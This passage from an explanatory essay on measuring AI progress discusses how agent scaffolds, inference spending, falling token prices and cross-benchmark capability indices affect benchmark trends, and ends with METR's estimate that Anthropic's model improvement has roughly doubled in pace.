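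Other studies found almost no effect. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 long AI research tasks, three times each, in three scaffold settings. Each model's best-run score differed by at most 0.035 between settings, and the models ranked in the same order. Average scores varied somewhat more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi, so the scaffold mainly affected consistency. The effect can also depend on the model. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of office-style work in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.698 and 0.923 across four scaffolds, while GLM-5.1's score stayed within 0.009.

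Some scaffold effects come from bugs. Kapoor and colleagues found that one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark contained test examples, and they discarded its results. On three other benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. An evaluator should therefore read a sample of the logs before attributing a low score to the model.

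The first check recommended more questions when a test is too short to separate the leaders, but that does little about scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much of the variation in published scores reflects lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. For pairs of a model and a scaffold, the answer was 0.94 to 0.99 on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For models alone it was only 0.15 to 0.84. Their formula for models is

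reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_E/(ts))

where V_M is the variance between models, V_MT and V_MS measure how much models' relative performance changes with the task and the scaffold, V_E is the remaining noise, and t and s are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. More tasks shrink the terms that contain t but leave V_MS/s unchanged. If V_MS is as large as V_M, a test with one scaffold cannot exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it has, whereas four scaffolds raise the limit to 0.8. On the actual benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would add at most 0.10. The exact figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

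### Teams of agents

A bare-model test provides almost no information about projects too large for one context. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents worked in parallel on shared code for nearly 2,000 sessions and wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel.

Anthropic's two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem came from still larger projects. In the first, published in September 2026, dozens of agents worked for 11 days and wrote about 6 billion tokens. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. Anthropic solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform that splits each statement into smaller ones and keeps a shared graph of which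 are ready to prove. Each statement had its own file, so agents did not edit one another's work.

The second proof was produced without Prove2Me. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, gave 1,000 agents general-purpose tools: a command line, a file editor, the proof checker Lean, version control and a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. One agent led the other 999. The team finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first proof took, and its proof was a seventh as long.

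The first result used an earlier model in a specialised scaffold and the second used a later model in a general one, so comparing them does not show how much the model improved. The second team also had many more agents, a list of 59 intermediate statements, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. To isolate the model's contribution, Anthropic would have to give the earlier model the same tools, lemmas and number of agents. The second run does show that, with this head start, a team no longer needed the specialised platform.

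Team size can also level off for reasons unrelated to the agents. When Martin and colleagues ran teams of 100 on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine removed the limit. Other limits come from how agents work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble working as long-lived peers without a hierarchy. The Fermat team had a leader, and its work split naturally into statements that a computer could check, so its success may not carry over to less orderly projects.

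A fair test of a team of agents compares it with a single agent that has the same total token budget, and also with the same number of agents working independently. Otherwise the evaluator may credit teamwork with a gain that came from extra inference-time compute.

### Scaffolds that models outgrow

Scaffolds often make up for a model's weakness, so they can add less when a newer model no longer has it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across six scaffolds, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6% across three. The range may be narrower partly because there were fewer scaffolds and less room left to improve on the test. Even so, a very simple scaffold came within a point of a full-featured one.

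Adding tools or steps to a scaffold can also lower a model's score. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent at the software company Vercel whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when engineers cut its tools from 15 to 2. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), four models handled cases under banking conduct rules. On average they got 90.5% right with a plain pipeline, 88.8% when they called tools in a loop and 87.3% when they had to search for the bank's policy. A reviewer step raised the average to 92.1%. One model, Qwen3.8-flash-next, scored 82.1% with the search and 93.6% with the reviewer.

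A safeguard that works well for one model can end another model's run before it finishes. OpenHands ends a run when an agent keeps repeating the same failed action, which saves tokens if the agent is stuck. In tests by Li and colleagues, this rule ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had sent an edit command without its required content. In one case, Kimi had completed its design but written no code when the run ended. The same design passed in two other scaffolds.

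Whether better models will make scaffolds unnecessary is disputed. Zhang and colleagues think they won't, because a model can only react to failures that the scaffold reports to it. They note that an automated redesign of the scaffold still raised GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 77.0% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. The second Fermat proof seems to suggest the opposite, because its agents did without the specialised system for organising the work, but they still had a proof checker and a shared database.

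This suggests that models can take over a scaffold's guidance more easily than its connections to the outside world. GPT-6 Astra had its best results on two of three benchmarks in PI, which offers only four tools. It also set its own time limits on more than half of its commands there. Kimi K3 did not do this, and it lost runs to commands that never returned. Li and colleagues compared six pairs of Kimi runs in detail. A way to resume interrupted answers decided the outcome in two pairs, while a reminder to recheck the work did not decide any.

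An old scaffold can hide progress even if it once raised scores. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says users may need to revisit instructions written for earlier models. Evaluators should test with at least one minimal scaffold as well as the old and new ones. If a new model does unexpectedly badly, they should remove added instructions one at a time.

### Models trained for one scaffold

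Developers can also train a model inside the scaffold they sell with it. The model then learns that scaffold's tool names and command formats along with more general skills. Li and colleagues cite RL experiments in which a single model's gain ranged from 0.6 points in its vendor's scaffold to 22.6 in a competitor's. The model may already have been well trained for its vendor's scaffold, leaving much more room for improvement in an unfamiliar one.

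Models do not always score highest in their vendor's own scaffold. Claude Opus 5 did best in Anthropic's Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but scored 7.9 points higher in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT-6 Astra scored higher in another scaffold than in OpenAI's Codex on all three benchmarks, by 2.2 to 4.8 points. These margins are small for single runs, so they are better evidence against a large advantage for the vendor's scaffold than for any particular ranking.

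Someone choosing a product should test each model in its vendor's scaffold, with equal time and token limits, and treat the result as a score for the model and scaffold together. Someone comparing the models themselves should test them in several scaffolds that all the models can use, including at least one from a third party, and publish the range of scores as well as the average. Forcing every model into one company's scaffold may favour that company, even though it looks neutral. A useful rule from *MedicalHarness* is to keep the tasks, model version, context window, deadline and computing set-up fixed, while letting prompts, tool formats and retry rules change with the scaffold.

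For a trend over time, the most doubtful cell is the old model in the new scaffold. If the developer trained only the new model on the new tool formats, the old model's score of 52 may be too low, and some of the 11-point interaction may reflect the old model's unfamiliarity with the commands. The evaluator can test this by translating the tools into the format the old model knows and spending equal effort on prompts for both models. If the old model's score then rises from 52 to 60, the interaction falls from 11 points to 3.

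If a new model scores the same as the old one in every scaffold, including its vendor's, tools are probably not masking progress. If it scores higher in only some of them, the size of the gain depends on which scaffold is used. In the invented example, a company that buys the new model gains 7 points if it has to keep its old scaffold and 30 if it can replace that too.

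## Fourth check: is the gain bought with higher spending?

When a score rises because a model reasons longer, makes more attempts or works in a larger team, someone has to pay for the extra computation on every task. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all later uses. If an extra $100 million of training improves a model that then does 10 billion tasks, the improvement costs one cent a task. Getting the same improvement through longer reasoning that adds ten cents to each task would cost $1 billion for those 10 billion tasks, and the total would keep growing with use.

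Gains that need ever more spending per task must eventually slow, because at some point the answer costs more than it is worth. If each step up an inference-scaling curve takes ten times the compute, a task that costs 10 cents today would cost $1 after one step, $10 after two and $100 after three. OpenAI went far up one of these curves with o3, spending about $3,000 per task to run it at high effort on the ARC-AGI puzzles (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025, *The Price of Progress*).

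### Separating better training from longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much of the improvement from reasoning models carries this recurring cost. His method requires a reasoning model and the base model it was built from. Ord used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and assumed that its base was the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Epoch AI had published both models' scores and the number of tokens they generated.

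1. Plot the reasoning model's scores against its output tokens, with the tokens on a logarithmic axis, and draw a straight line through the points.
2. Find the number of tokens the base model used, and read off the line what the reasoning model would score with that many.
3. Subtract the base model's actual score. The difference is the gain at equal tokens, which Ord calls the RL boost.
4. Assign the rest of the climb, up to the reasoning model's best score, to longer reasoning.

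| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, Sonnet 3.7 reasoned for up to 30 times as many tokens as the base model, at 30 times the cost. It gained 28 points over that range, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. On GPQA Diamond, the longer reasoning took more than 10 times the compute.

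Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had analysed the same pair of models and attributed about half of the gain to RL training and half to the extra tokens. They measured the effect of training by comparing the base model with Sonnet 3.7 with its hidden reasoning switched off. But Sonnet 3.7 still wrote out about twice as much working as the base model, as Ho and Berg acknowledged. On Ord's line for MATH, doubling the tokens is worth nearly 6 points. Counting those points as training would raise training's contribution from 6 of the 34 points to about 12, a large change but still less than half.

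Ord's percentages come from one pair of models made by one company, and the choice of base model is a guess. If Anthropic also improved the base before training Sonnet 3.7, the method includes that improvement in the RL boost, and the true share of longer reasoning is higher still. But Sonnet 3.5 was already a finished assistant, so the starting score includes the benefits of its post-training.

The straight line is also doubtful near either end of the scale, because scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Ord accepts that this exaggerates the 92% for AIME. Even with an S-shaped curve, the gain at equal tokens is still well below the gain from longer reasoning.

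A deeper problem with Ord's split is that nobody gave the base model 30 times the tokens, so one of the four scores needed for the third check is missing. That score would probably have been low, since a vote among 64 attempts added only 4 points to GPT-4o's score on AIME. RL made the extra tokens useful, so the 28 points on MATH depend on both the training and the tokens. Ord's split is therefore a better guide to what the improvement costs than to what caused it. Most of the improvement requires paying for extra tokens at every use.

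### Progress at constant cost

Ord's comparison covers one step, from a base model to a reasoning model, and says little about later generations. Gundlach and colleagues looked at many models released over time. They combined Epoch AI's benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate what each model's run had cost, and then fitted two equations for each benchmark:

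logit(score) = a + b·t

logit(score) = a′ + b′·t + c·log(cost)

Here t is time, and logit(score) is the score in log-odds, as in the third check. The slope b measures how fast scores rose overall, and b′ measures how fast they rose among models that cost the same to run. If b′ is close to b, higher spending explains little of the progress.

For GPQA Diamond, b′ was about half of b. Higher spending accounted for much less of the progress on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Ord found the opposite order, with GPQA Diamond depending least on longer reasoning and AIME most. The two analyses measure different things, because Ord counts tokens within one step and Gundlach and colleagues count dollars across many steps. A model that writes twice as many tokens at half the price per token is no more expensive in their data. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding gained a lot from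 RL that did not directly raise the cost of each answer. Their sample for SWE-bench Verified is small, with 19 models compared with 93 for GPQA Diamond, and a correlation between cost and score does not prove that the spending caused the gain. Still, the disagreement over AIME is a good reason not to apply Ord's 92% to later models.

### When the task grows too

Human labour also costs more on larger tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that much of the rise in AI's running costs comes from AI doing larger tasks. It proposes measuring the AI's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same task.

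Suppose a model can do a task for $20 that a person would do for $400, and its successor can do a task four times as large.

| | Human cost | AI cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, small task | $400 | $20 | 5% |
| New model, large task, same efficiency | $1,600 | $80 | 5% |
| New model, large task, much more compute | $1,600 | $400 | 25% |

In the second row, the AI costs four times as much only because the task is four times as large. Developers could repeat that step with a $6,400 task, and the AI would still cost the same fraction of the human price. In the third row, the AI costs twenty times as much. A factor of 4 comes from the larger task and a factor of 5 from spending more relative to the human price. Redwood uses the term "inference scaling" only for this factor of 5. Another twentyfold step would mean paying $8,000 for work that a person would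 do for $6,400.

Redwood expects a model's costs to rise roughly in proportion to task length at first. Beyond some length the returns get worse. For instance, eight times the compute might only double the length of task the model can do. Better models reach that point at longer task lengths. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this cheap kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts use invented data, so they illustrate the argument but do not test it. In a comment on the post, a reader suggests checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do.

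The objection applies well to time horizons, where later models score higher by finishing longer tasks. It applies less well to Ord's figures, because the questions on MATH, GPQA Diamond and AIME stayed the same. A person would charge no more to answer them in 2025 than in 2024, so if a model uses 30 times the tokens at the same price per token, its cost as a share of the human cost also rises 30 times. That share may still be tiny, which leaves plenty of room for more spending. For example, if a scientist would charge $50 to answer a question and a model's answer costs 30 cents, the model costs 0.6% as much.

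The calculation also has to include failures. Time horizons usually refer to a 50% chance of success, so at $80 per attempt, each successful task costs about $160, or 10% of the human price of $1,600. If checking each attempt costs another $100, the cost per success is ($80 + $100)/0.5 = $360, or 22.5%. This assumes that the user can try again after a failure, and the cost is higher if the failure does damage.

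### The falling price of a fixed score

How long a gain stays expensive depends on how quickly its price falls. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is about 8% of the original (0.53⁴), roughly a 13-fold fall.

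In their example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. Prices fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year for mathematics and 7 to 10 a year for game-based puzzles.

The rate also slows over time. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins. In a comment on the article, Nils H. Lehr adds that AI companies sell at a loss, so some of the fall may be a subsidy from investors. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the full analysis, with data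 since 2023.

Other estimates are lower. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices at a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the models that offered the best value, and by considerably less across all models. To isolate technical progress, they looked only at open-weight models, which have thin margins because any company can host and sell them. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms cut prices by a factor of about 3 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

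*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) is a stronger challenge to the 13-fold figure. It matches 21,024 posted prices to a scale of model capability and uses regression to estimate the price per token at constant model quality. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (0.51 in natural logarithms, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%). The fall came from better models entering the market, while the prices of individual models hardly changed. The study does not establish any decline in the price per completed task at constant quality.

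Much of the gap is probably due to the choice of models. Roodman picks the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu's index draws on the wider range of models on sale. A company that runs one narrow task and switches models whenever a cheaper one appears may see something like Roodman's rate, but one that stays with a single model will save much less.

Suppose a new model's gain costs 30 times what a user can afford. The user will be able to afford it after about 16 months if prices fall 13-fold a year, about 25 months if they fall 5-fold a year, and nearly seven years if they fall at Zhu's rate for tokens.

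### How an expensive gain becomes cheap

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies to Ord and also questions Ord's estimate that RL training scales poorly. It agrees that much of RL's benefit comes through longer outputs, and that users pay for these each time. But it doubts that this burden will last, because later training can turn a recurring cost into a one-off cost.

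One way to do this is distillation. A developer has an expensive model solve many problems with long reasoning, saves the written steps, and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model then produces similar reasoning at a lower price per token. Suppose the expensive model costs $5 a problem and the developer collects a million solutions, for a one-time cost of $5 million. If the smaller model does the same work for 20 cents a problem, it saves $4.80 each time, and the savings cover the $5 million after a little over a million problems, not counting the cost of training the smaller model.

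Developers can also train a model to reach the answer in fewer steps. Epoch AI cites Anthropic, which made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Better software for running models and newer chips also reduce the cost of each token.

A higher price per token can partly offset the saving from using fewer tokens. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to score about 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort for about the same score. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

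Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a software project that cost $50,000 with the first model able to finish it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Costs may fall more slowly outside benchmarks, because distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on tests and to be more brittle elsewhere, and because there is probably some size below which a model cannot be a capable general agent, however its developer trains it.

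Ord's objection has always been about cost. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord expected only a slight slowdown that year and thought time horizons might well keep rising, partly through higher spending. Falling prices weaken the inference that users will keep paying 30 times as much for the same answers, though they don't contradict Ord's measurement of Sonnet 3.7.

### GPT-6 Astra's score for 15% of the price

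OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 show how quickly this can happen. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes the average cost of a task alongside its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The figures here come from the firm's *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026).

| Model | Index score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost per task |
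|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +1 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +5 | $0.72 |

In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol but cost 64% more. By the end of the month, GPT-6.1 Sol offered 5 of those 6 points for about a third of what GPT-5.6 Sol had cost. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 on a revised version of the index at about 15% of the cost per task.

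Token counts alone would have misrepresented the change in spending. OpenAI set GPT-6 Astra's prices at 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a September note by Artificial Analysis (2026). Since the cost per task rose only 1.64 times, Astra must have used about a third fewer tokens, weighted by price. GPT-6.1 Sol produced 10% to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol but cost 31% less, partly because of a larger discount on text the system had already processed.

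The saving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol could come entirely from cheaper tokens. Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's for new input and output, and a tenth as much for cached input, so the same token use would cost between 10% and 20% as much, a range that includes the 15% figure. Outsiders cannot tell from a price list whether Sol is a smaller model, whether OpenAI distilled it from Astra, or whether OpenAI accepts a lower margin.

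The match in overall score also hides differences between tasks. On a separate index for coding agents, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 2 points below GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points below GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of that 3-point drop came from a test of questions about software, where GPT-6.2 Sol more often left out key facts. A company that uses GPT-6.2 Sol for such work would not get GPT-6 Astra's performance at 15% of the price.

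The top of the range also improved. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, with token prices 20% lower, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that it does better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Higher spending per task therefore probably doesn't explain that gain. None of these figures includes what a person would charge for the work, so they can't settle Redwood's conjecture about 2025.

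### Reading a plateau in dollars

The invented models A to D show how token prices can change the answer. Model A scored 40 with 1 million tokens in the first year, and model D scored 65 with 10 million in the fourth. Suppose A's run cost $10. If the price per token stayed the same, D's run cost $100, and anyone with only $10 to spend saw almost no progress in three years. If the price fell tenfold, D's run also cost $10, and the score rose 25 points at constant spending, even though the headline metric at 1 million tokens was flat.

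An evaluator should record the cost of every run and the date of the prices used, then draw two charts. One shows the best score available below a fixed cost, such as $1 or $10 a task. The other shows the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, which requires testing small, cheap models as well as the leaders. For suites in which later models do longer tasks, the evaluator should also report the cost per successful task as a share of what it would cost to pay a human to do it.

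The highest effort setting needs a separate check, because an evaluator who tests only at that setting may conclude that a model is far more expensive than it needs to be. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs with reasoning switched on, and that higher effort often added little accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort raised reasoning tokens' share of the cost from 76.7% to 85.5%. If other costs stayed the same, the total rose by about 60%.

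When a gain first appears at a high price, a forecaster should measure it again six months or a year later. If a cheaper model has reached the same score by then, and also does well on tasks its developer probably didn't train it for, the high price was temporary. If the price has barely fallen and each new gain costs a larger share of what a human would cost for the same work, the forecaster should expect progress on that axis to slow as the share approaches 100%.

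## Fifth check: what do many tests show together?

The first four checks look at one benchmark at a time, so they can't show whether a stall is specific to that benchmark. Combining results from many tests would help, but the set of tests in use keeps changing. Developers drop tests their models have saturated, and evaluators rarely go back to run old models on new tests. As a result, a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have almost no tests in common.

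### Joining old tests to new ones

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark together with the capability of each model. Its equation, which Lewis (2026) sets out in *General capability*, is

score = logistic(a × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, a. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a larger slope makes scores rise faster around that point.

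In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 0.2.

| Invented model | Score on the old test | Score on the new test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12% | not run | 120 |
| Q | 88% | 12% | 140 |
| R | not run | 88% | 160 |

P and R have no test in common, but Q has taken both tests. Q scored 88% on the old test. The logistic function gives 88% when x is 2, and 2 divided by the slope of 0.2 is 10, so Q is 10 points above the old test's difficulty. Q scored 12% on the new test, which puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, so the new test is 20 points harder than the old one. P is 10 points below the old test's difficulty and R is 10 points above the new test's, so R is 40 points more capable than P.

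The real slopes and difficulties are unknown at the start, so Epoch AI searches for the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the scores. Because the scores determine only relative distances, it fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The method's weak point is its reliance on models that have taken more than one test. According to Lewis, the index has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has taken only a minority of the tests. Suppose leaked answers raise Q's score on the new test from 12% to 27%. Q then seems to be only 5 points below that test, so the test's estimated difficulty falls by 5 points and R's estimated ability falls to 155, although R's own score hasn't changed. One such error does less damage when many models have taken both tests.

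### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon uses nearly the same equation, but it takes the difficulty of each task from people. METR measures or estimates how long a skilled person needs, t, and fits each model's successes and failures to

chance of success = logistic(a × (log h − log t))

The horizon, h, is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. A model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of length succeeds on 35% of 8-hour tasks, 77% of 1-hour tasks, and 80% of tasks that take about 48 minutes.

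To find a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it now has too few of these for the best models. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which is about eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months. Readers could therefore learn little from a run of similar estimates above 16 hours until METR added longer tasks.

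A model's fitted horizon can also fall when its results improve. Lewis reports that changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%. Those failures had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

### One line or two?

To test whether progress has changed pace, an evaluator can fit the index over time with a straight line, y = b₀ + b₁t, and then with a line that bends at some date τ:

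y = b₀ + b₁t + b₂ × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b₁ before τ and b₁ + b₂ after it. The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because b₂ can be zero. Two standard measures, AIC and BIC, therefore add a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is 2 points under AIC and the natural logarithm of the number of data points under BIC. Lower values are better.

Epoch AI applied this test to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 that had the highest score to date when they came out, tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and got the best fit at 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85.

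| Fit | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Line with one bend | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The bend improved the fit by about 9 points, while the penalty for its two extra parameters was 4 points under AIC and 5.7 under BIC. Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the draws and on BIC in about 80%. The size and date of the change are less certain. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

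The whole range of dates for the index falls before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, but those models could still be the cause. A continuous line can't jump, so if scores jumped in September, the best-fitting line would start climbing before then.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump when it fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures. It fitted each curve to earlier data and tested how well it predicted the next six months. On the ECI, METR's horizon and a mathematics index, two separate lines described the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. This result held across four ways of choosing the data, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

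The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

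### A flat quarter

Since September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. At a slightly slower pace of 13.6 points a year, it should rise by 3.4 points in a quarter. The 90% range for a single leading model extends about that far on either side of its score. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a range from 159.3 to 165.8.

A comparison between two models is subject to the errors in both scores. The ranges for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro imply standard errors of about 2.0 and 1.8 points, so the difference between two such models has a standard error of √(2.0² + 1.8²), or about 2.7. If capability grew by 3.4 points in a quarter, the index would still show no gain about one time in ten. As with single benchmarks, treating the errors as independent exaggerates the problem somewhat. Two flat quarters are much stronger evidence, because at the old pace capability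 would have grown by 6.8 points, and the index would show no gain only about 0.5% of the time.

Release dates also add noise. GPT-5 set the record at 150.0 on 7 August 2025. By 17 November the record had risen only to 150.3, although the trend implied a rise of almost 4 points. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 on 18 November and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 on 11 December, which put the record back on its trend. Announcing a plateau on 17 November would therefore have been a mistake.

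### A doubling at Anthropic

The largest recent claim of acceleration concerns one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3.

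The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025 it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

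Even among Anthropic's models, the choice of which to include matters. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and no other change of pace, but thinks the internal models rule that out. A pseudonymous commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than separate models would.

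Readers cannot check the rest. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

### Three explanations for the doubling

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025.

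Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI is the main cause, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, tripling algorithmic progress with the same experimental compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 by now because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, but people are poor judges of their own speed-up.

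Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that the compute for experiments stayed on its old path. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. This differs from the compute for training the final model, so METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle it. Tadepalli uses the model

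software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tripling progress through labour alone takes 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4, times as much labour. If research compute grows by the same factor as labour, each only has to triple. Labour then accounts for 55% of the increase, measured in logarithms, and AI accounts for less than that if some of the extra labour came from hiring. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. METR and Tadepalli may partly be dividing the same gain differently, because a company that buys more compute after AI makes its researchers faster would not have bought that compute without the AI.

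The third explanation is that Anthropic caught up with a change OpenAI had already made. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that each company sped up about twofold once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody credits the first speed-up to AI coding agents, which were too weak at the time. The second could also come from large-scale RL, which reached Anthropic later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise thinks that RL made some of the recent progress easier, but attributes a roughly twofold speed-up to the extra labour from AI.

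### Splitting the trend by company

The frontier follows whichever company leads, so it can accelerate even if no company does. Suppose company A starts at 150 and gains 10 points a year, while company B starts at 140 and gains 20. A leads for the first year and B leads afterwards. The frontier's slope doubles after a year, although both companies kept a constant pace.

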